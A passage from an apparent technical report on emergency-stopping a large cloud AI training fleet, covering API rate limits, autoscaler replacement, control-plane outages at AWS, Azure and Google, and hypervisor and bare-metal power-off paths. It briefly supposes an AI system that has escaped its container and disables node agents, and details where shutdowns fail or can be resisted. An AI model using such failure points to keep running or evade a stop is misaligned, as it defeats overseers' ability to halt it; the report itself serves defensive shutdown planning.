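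The default limits on EC2 make replacement slower than termination but don't prevent it. AWS accepts the last termination request for the example fleet after 575 seconds. If launches by the group count toward the ordinary limit and enough hosts are free, the group could have launched this many replacements by then:

1,000 + 2 × 575 = 2,150 instances

Those instances have 17,200 GPUs, and the group would keep launching two more instances per second. The replacements start from the same template as the old instances, so they may rejoin the same training job or have the same security flaw that let an intruder in.

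Customers with higher limits could have a worse problem. *Under the hood*, by Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, describes tests of very large clusters on Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). In the tests, Karpenter, a program that adds and removes nodes automatically, launched 2,000 nodes per minute but removed only about 1,430. At those speeds, replacements could arrive faster than the customer terminates the originals.

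The same team deliberately degraded 1,000 nodes to test automatic repair. The software detected the problem and replaced all 1,000 in under five minutes.

To prevent replacement, the customer has to change the target before terminating the machines:

1. Pause any software that can raise the target, such as Kubernetes autoscalers and scheduled scaling.
2. Set the group's minimum size and desired capacity to zero.
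3. Terminate the instances.
4. List everything still running and terminate any instances that were missed or newly launched.

A group's minimum size can block termination. K2 Cloud's *TerminateInstanceInAutoScalingGroup* describes a similar API from another provider, which returns an error if a termination would lower the group's desired capacity below its minimum. If a group of 12,500 instances had a minimum of 12,000, a customer could remove only 500 this way.

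Once the desired capacity is zero, the group starts removing instances by itself. The customer can also send termination requests to choose which machines go first and, on EC2, to skip the graceful shutdown.

Lowering the desired capacity in each termination call also prevents replacement, but it can lead to the loss of machines the customer wanted to keep. If the customer terminates many instances in one zone, AWS may try to restore the balance between zones by terminating instances in the others, including healthy ones.

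### The IceCube shutdown of 2019

Researchers ran into several of these problems on November 16, 2019, when they rented about 51,500 GPUs at once from AWS, Microsoft and Google, across 28 cloud regions. They were running simulations for IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole. *Running a Pre-Exascale, Geographically Distributed, Multi-Cloud Scientific Simulation* (Sfiligoi, Wuerthwein and colleagues, 2020) reports that shutting the fleet down was harder than starting it.

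The team first removed all waiting jobs from the queue. It let running GPU jobs finish and then released each machine, using a different method for each provider.

On AWS, the team configured the instances so that the service would not replace them, then sent each machine a job that shut down its operating system. This method requires no termination request for each instance, so the API limits on such requests should not slow it down. It works only if the machines still accept and run jobs.

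On Azure, the team had created more than 200 scale sets. It set each scale set's target to the number of machines already running, to prevent new launches. It then had to call the API for each machine, because shutting a machine down from the inside does not deallocate it.

The team used a similar procedure on Google Cloud, where the instance groups would otherwise have replaced every machine that shut down. The paper calls these groups "unmanaged", but automatic replacement is a feature of Google's managed instance groups.

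The team had tested these procedures beforehand, but in some regions, bugs caused removal requests to start additional machines. The automated tools could not remove these thousands of extra machines, so the researchers had to shut them down manually through the website of a provider they were not authorized to name. Sfiligoi and colleagues write that in a similar run they would add tools to find and remove unexpected instances quickly.

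The paper gives two durations for the shutdown, a little over an hour in one passage and about an hour and a half in another. Most of that time may have been spent waiting for jobs to finish. The longest jobs ran on M60 GPUs, where the team's test job had taken 95 minutes, so one that began just before the shutdown could account for the full hour and a half. An emergency stop would not wait for jobs to finish, so the IceCube durations are weak evidence of how fast the machines could have been stopped.

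### Stopping the jobs instead of the machines

A customer can also end the programs and leave the machines running. Kubernetes runs programs in Pods, which are groups of one or more containers on a single machine, or node. A large training job often has one Pod per node, so the example fleet would have 12,500 Pods. The customer deletes the job through the cluster's own API, and Kubernetes then ends the Pod on each node. These requests do not count toward EC2's limit on terminating instances.

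Software can restart jobs as well as replace machines. If a customer deletes only a job's Pods, Kubernetes creates new ones, so the customer has to delete or suspend the job itself. Before doing that, the customer should pause any job queue, because it may start another program on the freed GPUs.

Slurm, a job scheduler that many supercomputers and AI clusters use, works similarly. Its `scancel` command ends jobs, and administrators can mark a partition (a set of machines with a queue) as "down" so that waiting jobs do not start. Marking it down does not stop jobs that are already running, so a full stop requires both steps.

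The best measurement of stopping jobs at this scale comes from Google. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes a test on a GKE cluster with 130,000 nodes, twice the officially supported maximum. The test used Kueue, a Kubernetes add-on that decides when jobs can run.

The test began with a training job of 130,000 Pods, which took 3 minutes 40 seconds to start. The engineers then removed this job, filled half the cluster with 65,000 low-priority Pods, and submitted eight higher-priority jobs totaling 104,000 Pods. To make room, Kueue stopped 39,000 of the low-priority Pods in 93 seconds, or about 420 per second. At that rate, stopping the example fleet's 12,500 Pods would take about 30 seconds.

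Later in the test, the engineers added a high-priority service and then reduced it by half. Kueue used the freed capacity to restart jobs it had stopped earlier. This is useful in ordinary operation, but in an emergency Kueue could restart work the customer wants to stop.

An ordinary GKE cluster may be slower. For clusters of more than 500 nodes, Google Cloud tells customers to expect an average of 100 Pod deletions per second. At that rate, the example fleet would take about two minutes, and a fleet of 25,000 nodes a little over four. Deleting other Kubernetes objects uses the same capacity and can slow this further.

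Massri and Różacki do not report how long it took to remove the 130,000-Pod job or to shut down the nodes afterwards. They also do not give the Pods' grace period, which is the time a program has to finish before Kubernetes forces it to stop. A long grace period would keep the accelerators busy after the order to stop.

Google Cloud advises customers who want the autoscaler to empty nodes efficiently to avoid long grace periods and strict PodDisruptionBudgets, which limit how many of a program's Pods can be unavailable at once. These budgets can delay software that empties nodes gradually, but deleting the Pods directly bypasses them.

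Stopping jobs is attractive when the alarm may be false, because the machines remain available. The customer doesn't have to relaunch the example fleet, which would take an hour and a half or more under EC2's default limits. Jeedigunta and colleagues report that Anthropic runs a job scheduler on EKS, so it may have this option for some of its work on AWS.

The order can fail because it depends on software inside the machines. An intruder who controls a node's operating system can run programs outside Kubernetes or disable the agent that carries out its instructions. An AI system that has escaped its container might do the same. If the customer suspects either, it can stop the jobs first to end most of the computation quickly, but it still has to terminate the machines.

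### How long it took to remove 100,000 machines

The largest measured shutdown of cloud machines described here is Amazon's. In July 2025, AWS announced that its EKS service supported clusters of up to 100,000 nodes, which could contain 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs at eight per node (*Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster*, 2025). AWS offers clusters of this size only to customers it selects, according to its *EKS Scalability best practices*.

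For the test, Jeedigunta and colleagues used Karpenter to launch 100,000 EC2 instances of several types in 50 minutes. Updating the system image on every instance then took about four hours because Karpenter limited how many it disrupted at once. Finally, they removed all the instances in 70 minutes, or about 24 per second.

This is close to the speed that EC2's default limits allow. Terminating 100,000 instances from one account in one region would take:

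(100,000 − 1,000) ÷ 20 = 4,950 seconds, or 82.5 minutes

The match may be a coincidence. Amazon's engineers do not explain what determined the speed, and they may have had higher API limits but lost time elsewhere, for example while Karpenter emptied each node before removing it. They also do not say whether the 70 minutes ended when the nodes left the Kubernetes cluster or when the instances had fully shut down.

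If the time is proportional to the number of nodes, the example fleet would take 8 minutes 45 seconds. That is slightly less than the 9 minutes 35 seconds it would take just to submit the requests under EC2's default limits. AWS engineers tested an orderly reduction of a cluster they had prepared, and they do not report how many of its nodes had accelerators.

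## What the regional control plane does with the requests

The API replies once it has recorded a request to terminate an instance, and the control plane terminates the instance afterwards. This is called an asynchronous workflow. A script can therefore receive 12,500 successful replies while much of the fleet is still computing.

To stop an instance, the control plane has to send a command to the host running it, change the instance's recorded state and update the network so that other machines stop sending traffic to the instance. Only the command to the host stops the chips. The records and the network still matter in a mass stop, because a control plane that cannot read or change its records may also be unable to send the command.

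### How a command reaches the host

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, the system that runs programs on Google's own servers. Borg divides the servers into cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines, and runs programs on them as tasks. In 2015, some of these tasks ran the virtual machines that Google rents to cloud customers.

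Ending a task takes five steps:

1. The request goes to the Borgmaster, the cell's controller.
2. The Borgmaster runs as five copies. One elected copy, the master, makes every change to the cell's records, including terminations.
3. The master prepares a message for the Borglet, an agent program on the host.
4. One of the five copies delivers the message when it next polls that Borglet, which happens every few seconds.
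5. The Borglet ends the task and reports the machine's new state at a later poll.

Delivery is fast because 95 percent of polling intervals are shorter than ten seconds. If the example fleet formed one cell, each copy would poll 2,500 hosts, and roughly 11,900 of the 12,500 would receive their commands within ten seconds of the master preparing them. But a single master has to record all 12,500 changes. If it fails, nobody can terminate a task through Borg until the other copies elect a new one, which typically takes about ten seconds but can take up to a minute in a large cell.

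EC2 controls its physical servers, which AWS calls "droplets", with software called DropletWorkflow Manager, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Each manager is responsible for a set of servers in an availability zone and holds a lease on each one. A lease is a record that expires unless the manager finishes checking the server's state every few minutes.

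If the lease on a server expires, EC2 cannot change the state of any instance there until a manager obtains a new lease. With one eight-GPU instance per server, stopping the example fleet requires 12,500 valid leases. AWS does not say that a termination has to wait for the next check, so the few minutes between checks do not necessarily delay each termination.

The lease also lets EC2 register a shutdown that begins inside an instance. Without a lease, shutting down the operating system from inside probably still ends the computation, but EC2's records continue to show the instance as running. A job that shuts down its own machine, the method the IceCube team used on AWS, might therefore work as a fallback when the control plane is broken.

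A separate system, Network Manager, distributes network settings to instances and network equipment after terminations as well as launches. This need not delay the stop, since the accelerators can be idle before the rest of the network has its new settings.

### Whether 12,500 terminations are a large burst

AWS, Microsoft and Google do not say in their outage reports how many instances a region can terminate per second, so any estimate must be inferred from other figures.

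Verma and colleagues report that several Borg cells received more than 10,000 new tasks per minute. Over a long period, tasks have to leave a cell about as fast as they arrive, so those cells must also have handled more than 10,000 endings per minute, or about 167 per second. At that rate, 12,500 terminations would take 75 seconds.

That comparison is rough, and the figure is from 2015. Many Borg tasks finish by themselves, and most are programs in containers that share a machine with other tasks, so ending one is less work than shutting down a whole server. But a cell has to find a suitable machine for each new task, which termination does not require. Requests of this size were not unusual at Google even in 2015. In a conference talk, Wilkes (2015), a co-author of the Borg paper, started 10,000 copies of a small program with one command.

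For EC2, the best evidence is Amazon's large Kubernetes test, which ran at about 24 instances per second. At that rate, it would take a little under nine minutes to get through the example fleet. A region may be able to go faster, because something other than the control plane may have limited the test.

EC2's default limits let a single account submit the fleet's terminations at an average of about 22 per second. The control plane can probably keep up with that rate, so the API limits would be the slowest step. But if the customer splits the fleet among 13 accounts, all 12,500 requests can arrive within seconds, and the control plane may become the slowest step. Extra accounts or higher limits could therefore save less time than the submission formula predicts.

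The burst is more unusual for its concentration than for its size. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) describes Azure data centers as divided into clusters of about 1,000 servers, each with its own controller. If Azure still works this way, the example fleet would fill twelve and a half clusters, and a mass stop would order each controller to shut down every server it has. The 13 controllers can work in parallel, so at an invented rate of five terminations per second each, they would need 200 seconds.

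During that outage, Microsoft's engineers did send an update to every server in seven clusters at once, about 7,000 servers in total, instead of following the usual gradual procedure. The update was faulty and disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters from the network. Microsoft does not say how long the update took to reach the servers.

On this evidence, 12,500 terminations are probably a moderate burst for a large region. A healthy control plane could process them in one to ten minutes, but an overloaded one can take hours.

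### When terminations do not finish

On May 19 and 20, 2025, a backlog of unfinished terminations slowed operations on all types of virtual machine in some Google Cloud regions. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) traces the outage to a configuration change that affected how one component reported the state of virtual machines to others. The change left Spot VMs, cheaper machines that Google can take back at any time, stuck partway through termination.

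The delays began at 8:23 PM Pacific time and peaked at about 3:40 AM in the Iowa and Northern Virginia regions. At the peak, the median time for an operation such as creating or deleting a machine had risen from seconds to minutes, and the slowest operations took hours instead of minutes. Google began to reverse the change at 3:29 AM and finished at 3:55 AM. Operations had returned to normal speed by 5:15 AM.

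Google's cap on operations in progress makes such delays worse. If each stop takes ten minutes instead of the 90 seconds assumed earlier, the time to stop the example fleet rises from 37.5 minutes to 4 hours 10 minutes.

Even on a normal day, the slowest operations take minutes, and the instances aren't all stopped until those operations finish. If 1 percent of operations are this slow, they affect 125 instances with 1,000 GPUs.

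A software fault, not the number of terminations, caused the May backlog. In a healthy region, terminations from a mass stop would finish and leave the queue. The outage is still the closest published case to a mass stop that goes wrong, because unfinished terminations slowed the system that has to carry out new ones. Google Cloud stopped charging for the stuck machines but does not report how many there were or whether any were still computing.

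### The EC2 outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, AWS lost much of its ability to manage instances in its Northern Virginia region. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that other AWS systems depend on. Two copies of a program were updating the list of addresses that computers use to find DynamoDB. One copy was unusually slow and overwrote the current list with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list because it was outdated, which left DynamoDB without an address.

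EC2's managers need DynamoDB to complete their checks on the servers, so the failure spread to the leases:

| Time (PDT) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:48 PM, October 19 | DynamoDB becomes unreachable, and the server checks begin to fail |
| 11:48 PM to 2:24 AM | Leases on servers gradually expire |
| 2:25 AM | DynamoDB is back, and the managers start to obtain new leases |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers throttle incoming work and begin to restart managers |
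| 5:28 AM | The managers have leases on all servers, and delayed network updates begin to go out |
| 6:21 AM | Network updates start to slow down under the backlog |
| 10:36 AM | Network updates are back to normal speed |
| 11:23 AM | Engineers begin to relax the throttling |
| 1:50 PM | All EC2 APIs work normally |

Repairing DynamoDB did not restore EC2. The managers had to obtain so many leases at once that their attempts timed out, and each failure put another attempt in the queue. The system was fully occupied but made no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse. AWS had no established recovery procedure, and an hour and 49 minutes passed before engineers began the throttling and restarts that worked.

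Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manager can complete ten leases per second and works on all pending attempts in parallel. If 12,500 attempts start together, they would all take about 1,250 seconds to finish. With a time limit of 300 seconds, every attempt expires first, and the manager begins again with the same 12,500. If an engineer admits only 2,000 at a time, each batch succeeds in 200 seconds, and all the servers have leases after about 21 minutes. The manager works at the same speed but no longer works on attempts that will expire. Restarting a manager helps in the same way, by emptying the queue.

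A mass termination could collapse in the same way if its internal steps have time limits and too many start at once. The API limits that slow a customer down also make such a collapse less likely.

The expired leases would have been the main obstacle for a customer who wanted to stop a fleet that night. EC2 could not terminate an instance on a server without a lease, and some servers may have had none until 5:28 AM, five hours and 40 minutes after the outage began. The network backlog included updates for instances that customers or AWS had terminated during the outage, so some terminations did go through. AWS describes the failed launches in detail but gives no failure rate for terminations, so it is unclear how much of a fleet a customer could have stopped at, say, 3 AM.

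The customer might not have been able to give the order at all. Many users had trouble signing in to the AWS console until 1:25 AM, and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 AM. AWS also had to repair some of its internal tools, which it had done by 1:15 AM. The same fault impaired all three at once for almost an hour and a half.

Engineers had to add throttling during the recovery, and launches failed with "request limit exceeded" errors. Customers can therefore expect the limits that AWS publishes on an ordinary day, but AWS can impose lower ones during an outage. AWS also said it would make its network update system slow down incoming work when the queue grows long. If terminations count as incoming work there, a large enough mass stop could slow itself down, though possibly only its network updates and not the shutdown of the machines.

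### Retries and the Azure outage of February 2026

Azure had an outage on February 2 and 3, 2026, in which its own software made an overload worse. Customers in several regions got errors when they tried to create, delete, start or stop virtual machines.

According to the final review in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the incident began at 18:03 UTC on February 2. A routine security job began to block anonymous access to storage accounts that Microsoft manages. Because of a data error, it also blocked accounts that need to allow anonymous access, including those that store extension packages, which are small programs that configure and manage virtual machines. New machines could not download the packages, and these failures held up other work.

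Microsoft's preliminary review gave 19:46 UTC as the start of the outage. In the final timeline, 19:46 is when engineers connected the problems in different regions, and monitoring had detected failures in some regions as early as 18:29. The outage lasted ten hours and 19 minutes counted from the later start, or just over 12 hours from the earlier start.

Engineers disabled the job at 21:18 and then reopened the storage accounts region by region. At 00:07 on February 3, several heavily used accounts in the eastern United States came back. A minute later, the work that had been waiting for them overwhelmed the service that supplies managed identities. Azure gives these credentials to machines and programs so that they can use other services without a stored password.

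Other Azure components automatically retried their failed identity requests, which added to the load. Azure then redirected the retries to West US and overloaded the service there too. From 00:08 to 06:05, customers in both regions had failures creating, updating or deleting resources that use managed identities.

Retries can multiply when a request passes through several layers of software. If each of three layers makes up to three attempts, one original request can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the service at the bottom. For 12,500 terminations, that would be 337,500 requests. Microsoft does not say how many layers retried or how often. Its engineers added capacity at 00:50 and 02:00, but the backlog overwhelmed it both times. At 03:55, they began removing all traffic from the service so it could recover without load, and they gradually restored traffic from 04:25.

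A fleet without managed identities might have avoided this second failure. It is less clear why deletions failed in the first, since deleting a machine should not require an extension package. Perhaps deletions shared queues with the blocked work.

An earlier Azure outage shows more clearly how launches can interfere with other operations. *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's timeline for September 10, 2025, describes how a fault in one availability zone of the East US 2 region spread to a second. Azure redirected new machines from the first zone to the second, which began to throttle requests at 10:02 UTC. By 11:20, automatic retries were overloading the second zone.

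At 12:00, Microsoft stopped placing new machines in the first zone. Operations on existing machines there were back to normal 40 minutes later. Microsoft did the same in the second zone at 13:30, and operations on existing machines there began to improve at 15:05, more than five hours after the throttling started. Blocking launches can therefore help a mass stop by preventing replacements and by leaving more of the control plane's capacity for terminations.

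Failures of this kind can be confined to one zone. Workspot's *Azure Service Alert* (2025) reproduces a Microsoft summary of an outage on May 29, 2025, when create, delete, start and stop operations returned errors in a single zone of the East US region for more than seven hours. If a training fleet is entirely in one zone, such an outage can affect all of it, even if Microsoft's other customers barely notice.

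Machines that change state together can also create a surge in load without any customer request. On February 7, 2026, an Azure data center in the West US region lost power. Generators were supplying the entire site again by 11:29 UTC, but the last servers did not recover until 23:30, 12 hours later. Storage problems caused part of the delay. Microsoft also reports that the number of servers needing repair at once strained the shared regional systems that check machines' health and power state. A mass stop could put a similar load on those systems if Azure treats the stopped servers as failures to repair, although an orderly termination should not look like a failure.

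Microsoft had another overload on September 30 and October 1, 2026. According to its review of the outage, a temporary pause on updates to network gateways expired, and many updates resumed within a short period. An earlier software change had also made each configuration request slower to process. The two effects multiplied, because the load on a controller is the number of requests per second times the work each one takes. Together they overwhelmed shared network controllers across 33 regions, despite the existing throttling. The outage affected management of network services, not of virtual machines, but it is recent evidence that Azure's regional controllers can still fail under a sudden burst.

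### Requests that fail before they enter the queue

A termination request can also fail when the cloud provider first checks it. On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud rejected API requests around the world because Service Control, the program that checks that each request is authorized and within the customer's quota, had crashed. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full report.

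At about 10:45 AM Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered Service Control's database, which copied it to all regions within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields and crashed again each time it restarted. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty check within 40 minutes.

Most regions then recovered, but the Iowa region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. So many copies of Service Control restarted there at once that they overloaded the database they read from. Google said the program lacked randomized exponential backoff, which AWS recommends that customers use in their own scripts.

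Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's updates, lists Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine rental service, among the affected products. Google does not break down the errors by type of request. But Service Control checks every API request, so attempts to stop or delete machines must have been among those at risk. The updates also state that existing rented infrastructure was not affected, so customers' machines kept running while the interface for stopping them was returning errors.

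Google said it would change Service Control to "fail open", meaning it lets requests through if one of its own checks breaks. This is better for an emergency stop because a fault in a quota check would no longer block a termination.

Azure also routes management requests through a single service, Azure Resource Manager. Microsoft reports that on December 8, 2025, an automated system replaced a key that Resource Manager needed to read its authorization rules. For a little over three hours, management requests failed in Azure Government, a separate cloud for US government customers. The failures affected the web portal, the API and both command-line tools. All of these send their requests through Resource Manager, so switching from one to another does not help in this kind of outage.

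### Why a fleet outlives its control plane

In all these management system outages, most machines that were already running kept running. AWS states that existing EC2 instances "remained healthy" throughout the October outage, and Google reports the same for running virtual machines in May 2025. AWS designs for this behavior, which is known as static stability.

Verma and colleagues describe a similar design at Google. A Borglet keeps working if it loses contact with the Borgmaster, so its tasks stay up even if all five copies of the Borgmaster fail. The Borgmaster was available 99.99 percent of the time, which still allows about 53 minutes of downtime per year. If tasks needed the Borgmaster to keep running, every program in a cell could go down together for that long.

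Disabling the control plane therefore leaves the fleet running and removes the usual means of stopping it. Microsoft did this deliberately in 2012, when a leap-day date error prevented new virtual machines from starting properly. To keep customers from making things worse for their running applications, Microsoft turned off service management in every cluster worldwide at 6:55 PM Pacific time on February 28. Most clusters had it back by 5:23 AM the next day.

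For those ten and a half hours, customers could not deploy, update, stop or scale their applications. Microsoft explained that applications already running did not need service management. Anyone who wanted to shut down a fleet the normal way would have had to wait.

A freeze is more useful after the machines have stopped, because it keeps an intruder or an autoscaler from launching new ones. After the 2012 outage, Microsoft said it would build finer controls that could disable some functions and leave others working. With such controls, a provider could block launches during an emergency and still accept terminations.

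Cutting the connection between the controller and the hosts can increase the number of running programs. If a Borg host fails to answer several polls, the master marks it as down and restarts its tasks on other machines. The host may still be working, and then two copies run until contact returns and the master orders the host to end the duplicates. Borg limits how fast it restarts tasks from unreachable hosts because it cannot distinguish a mass failure from a broken network. A training job that fills the whole fleet would also have few spare machines to restart on.

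When a host's lease expires, EC2 freezes the state of its instances, so those that are running continue to run. A lease could instead require the host to stop its work on expiry. A provider could then stop a fleet by not renewing its leases, even if no command got through. But under such a rule, the failure of one database in October 2025 would have shut down customers' machines across AWS's Northern Virginia region.

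Network equipment often follows the same principle. In the September 2026 outage, some Azure gateways restarted and could not get their settings from the overloaded controllers. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last working settings from their own storage and restored the connections.

A long outage can interfere with running work by preventing programs from renewing credentials. Many programs use temporary credentials to reach storage and other services, and they lose access when those credentials expire. According to AWS, this happened in October 2025 on machines that run Redshift, its data analysis service. Automated systems tried to replace the machines but could not launch new ones, which left some customers unable to use their data for many hours. A training program could similarly fail if it could no longer read its data or save a checkpoint. A program that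 already has everything it needs on its own machines would be unaffected, so a customer cannot rely on expired credentials to stop a fleet.

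## The stop command on virtual and bare-metal hosts

Once the control plane has processed a termination, it sends a command to the server. For a virtual machine, the provider usually signals the operating system inside the instance (the guest) and gives it some time to shut down. The hypervisor then removes the machine, even if the guest has not finished shutting down. A bare-metal instance has no hypervisor, so the command goes to separate hardware that can reset the server or cut its power.

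On both virtual and bare-metal hosts, the provider can force a stop even if the customer's operating system has not shut down. Depending on the provider and the request options, it may do so immediately or wait up to six hours.

### Removing a virtual machine

EC2 servers follow a design called Nitro, in which AWS's own software runs on cards with their own processors, separate from the main board where customers' programs run. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes one of these cards, the Nitro Controller, as the only gateway between the server and EC2's control plane. A command to terminate a virtual machine takes this route:

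1. The control plane sends the command to the Nitro Controller over a dedicated network.
2. The Controller checks who sent the command and whether the sender has permission for it, and logs the call.
3. The Controller passes the command to the hypervisor through a private channel inside the server.
4. The hypervisor signals the guest to shut down, unless the customer has asked AWS to skip this.
5. The hypervisor removes the virtual machine.

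AWS does not describe the last step in detail, but the hypervisor assigns processors, memory and GPUs to each virtual machine, so it can presumably take them back without the guest's cooperation. An intruder who controls the guest can ignore the signal in step 4. Blocking step 5 is much harder, because the intruder would first have to break out of the virtual machine. Even then, the hypervisor has no network connection or command line for the intruder to use.

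The Nitro Controller waits for commands and never opens a connection to the control plane, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. AWS chose this for security, because any attempt by a card to initiate contact is then a clear sign of a fault or an intrusion. The design also means a command does not have to wait for the server to check in.

The drawback is that the Controller never checks whether its instances should still be running. If the network between the control plane and the Controller fails, the instances keep running until AWS repairs the connection or reaches the server another way.

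AWS gives each part of the control plane permission only for the operations it needs, so an internal tool for stopping a whole fleet would need permission to terminate instances on every server involved. AWS would have to grant that permission before an emergency. AWS does not say whether it has such a tool.

### Cutting power to a bare-metal server

A bare-metal EC2 instance has no hypervisor to receive the Nitro Controller's commands. According to AWS, the Controller instead starts, stops and resets the server through the Nitro Security Chip and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board that can typically switch the server on and off.

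The chip controls the reset pins of the main board, including those of its processors and the BMC. Each time the server starts, the chip holds the processors in reset, where they run no instructions, until the Controller has checked the firmware, the built-in software that operates the hardware. On bare metal, AWS also uses the chip to prevent the processors from changing that firmware, so an intruder with full control of the operating system can't reprogram the components that switch the server off.

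AWS does not say whether stopping a bare-metal instance cuts the power or only holds the processors in reset, and its description of the reset pins doesn't mention accelerators. Resetting a server normally resets its GPUs too, and GPUs depend on the processors for new work, so either method should leave the GPUs idle almost immediately.

Oracle's design gives customers more control over the server. Carne explains in *First principles baking security into the cloud* that no Oracle software runs on a bare-metal instance and that customers can modify its firmware. That includes the firmware of the BMC, which carries out the power-off command on an ordinary server.

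In January 2019, the security firm Eclypsium planted its own code in the BMC of a bare-metal server at another cloud provider. It returned the server, rented it again and found the code still there. Code like this could in principle ignore an order to cut the power.

Carne says Oracle designs its servers' power distribution circuits to switch components off reliably, whatever state the software or firmware is in. Oracle's control plane restarts each server this way before assigning it to a customer, which erases any malicious program left in memory. According to Oracle's *Secure Compute*, every type of instance goes through a power cycle between customers.

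Oracle therefore uses its power controls routinely, as customers come and go. To stop the whole Abilene fleet, Oracle would have to use them on at least 25,000 servers within a short time, and it does not publish how fast it can do that.

Most of Oracle's AI fleets probably run on bare metal. Computer Weekly's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* quotes Nathan Thomas, a senior vice-president at Oracle, as saying that the company's largest customers deploy bare metal and manage it with their own software. If the power controls fail on these fleets, Oracle cannot use a hypervisor to stop the instances instead.

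### How long Amazon waits for the guest

Before EC2 removes a virtual machine, it normally sends the machine's operating system a signal equivalent to pressing the power button. The signal follows ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface), a standard that operating systems use to manage power. On Linux, a program called systemd typically responds by ending the other programs and then shutting the system down.

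Customers cannot set how long EC2 waits, according to AWS's *How instance termination works*. AWS gives the limit for a stop as "a few minutes." In a question on AWS's forum, *How does AWS know whether an EC2 instance rebooted "cleanly"?*, a customer reports a hard reset about four minutes after requesting a reboot. That is one observation on a custom version of Linux, and termination may have a different limit.

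The customer had configured the machine to run a custom procedure when it received the power-button signal. An intruder who controls the guest could do the same and keep the accelerators busy until the forced shutdown.

Bare-metal servers with x86 processors (Intel or AMD) do not support this cooperative shutdown. EC2 therefore does not need to wait for the operating system, so even an ordinary termination is probably abrupt.

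AWS's four termination methods differ in whether they ask the guest first and in what they do about a stuck instance:

| Method | Asks the guest to shut down | If the instance gets stuck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Yes | AWS forces termination after several hours |
| Skip OS shutdown | No | Presumably the same |
| Force | Yes | Forced shutdown after a timeout |
| Force and skip OS shutdown | No | Forced shutdown |

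The name "force" is misleading because, with that option alone, AWS gives a healthy instance as much time to shut down as in an ordinary stop. A customer who wants the fastest stop has to include both options in the request.

AWS introduced the first option on July 23, 2025, with *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown* (2025). Until then, customers had to wait for the attempt at a graceful shutdown. AWS introduced the second on August 1, with *Amazon EC2 now supports force terminate for EC2 instances* (2025). An emergency script written before these releases uses neither option unless someone has updated it.

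An instance can remain stuck for much longer than a few minutes. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance termination issues* lists shutdown scripts that are still running and a problem with the host as possible causes. EC2 forces termination automatically only after "several hours." AWS does not explain how this fits with the hard shutdown after a few minutes. Perhaps the hard shutdown handles most slow operating systems, and the forced termination handles cases where the hard shutdown fails.

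Customers should request force at the start instead of waiting until machines get stuck. AWS announced the option for instances stuck in the "shutting-down" state, but it also states that the command-line version does not work in that state. One of these statements must be wrong or out of date. If the first request includes both options, customers don't need to know which statement is correct, and they avoid using more of the API allowance on a second round of requests.

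If forced termination fails too, AWS tells customers to wait several hours and then ask for help on its forum or open a support case. This process is far too slow for an emergency, and someone at AWS would have to deal with the server directly.

How much time a customer saves by skipping the graceful shutdown depends on the API limits. From one account, AWS takes 575 seconds to accept termination requests for the whole example fleet. If one of the last machines hangs and AWS forces it down after four minutes, the total is:

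575 + 240 = 815 seconds, or 13 minutes 35 seconds

Skipping the graceful shutdown would reduce this to a little over 575 seconds. If the customer has spread the fleet over 13 accounts, all the requests can go through in the initial burst, and the four minutes make up nearly all of the delay. If the fleet is in a single account, a hung machine in the first burst adds no delay, because it is off before AWS has accepted the last request. This is another reason to stop the machines under suspicion first.

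AWS warns that a forced shutdown may lose recent file changes, which operating systems hold in memory before writing them to disk. If a training program is saving a checkpoint at that moment, the file may be incomplete. The customer would then have to resume from an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work done since, but would not lose the model.

### The same choice on Azure, Oracle and Google Cloud

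Azure has a fast version of each of its three stop commands. Microsoft's *Virtual Machines* lists `skipShutdown` for powering off, which requests a non-graceful shutdown, and `forceDeallocate` for deallocation. Both options are off by default. Microsoft added `skipShutdown` in May 2019, according to *Azure Virtual Machine PowerOff now available with fast shutdown* (2019), six years before AWS offered its equivalent.

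The third is force delete, which skips the graceful shutdown and some of the cleanup to delete the machine as fast as possible, according to Microsoft's *Delete a VM and attached resources*. Microsoft advises against it for anyone who wants to reuse the machine's virtual disks, so it is a poor choice if those disks hold checkpoints or evidence.

Force delete also works on a whole scale set, so a customer who deletes the fleet one scale set at a time can skip the graceful shutdown. Microsoft does not say in these documents how long Azure waits for a guest to shut down when the customer uses none of the fast options.

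Customers can also set a delay on scale sets. Microsoft's *Virtual machine scale sets terminate notification* describes a setting that warns the programs on a machine before Azure deletes it. The example command sets the time to 10, presumably minutes. The setting is useful when a scale set shrinks routinely, but a customer should find out beforehand whether force delete overrides it.

Oracle gives the guest longer to shut down than AWS does. Oracle's *Invoke-OCIComputeInstanceAction* lists two ways to stop an instance. `SOFTSTOP` sends the operating system a shutdown command, waits 15 minutes and then powers the instance off, while `STOP` powers it off without waiting.

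"Stop" means an immediate power-off in the API, but the "Stop" button in Oracle's web console starts the graceful version with the 15-minute wait unless the customer chooses otherwise, according to Oracle's *Stopping, Starting, or Restarting an Instance*. This difference can mislead a customer who switches between the two. If someone clicks the button in an emergency, a machine that doesn't respond to the shutdown request could keep running for another 15 minutes.

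Oracle customers can also group instances into an instance pool and manage them together. Oracle's *Stopping and Starting the Instances in an Instance Pool* describes a single command that powers off every instance in the pool, and a graceful version of it. Using one command for the whole pool may avoid Oracle's unpublished limits on compute requests. Oracle does not say how quickly the command reaches the last server in a large pool.

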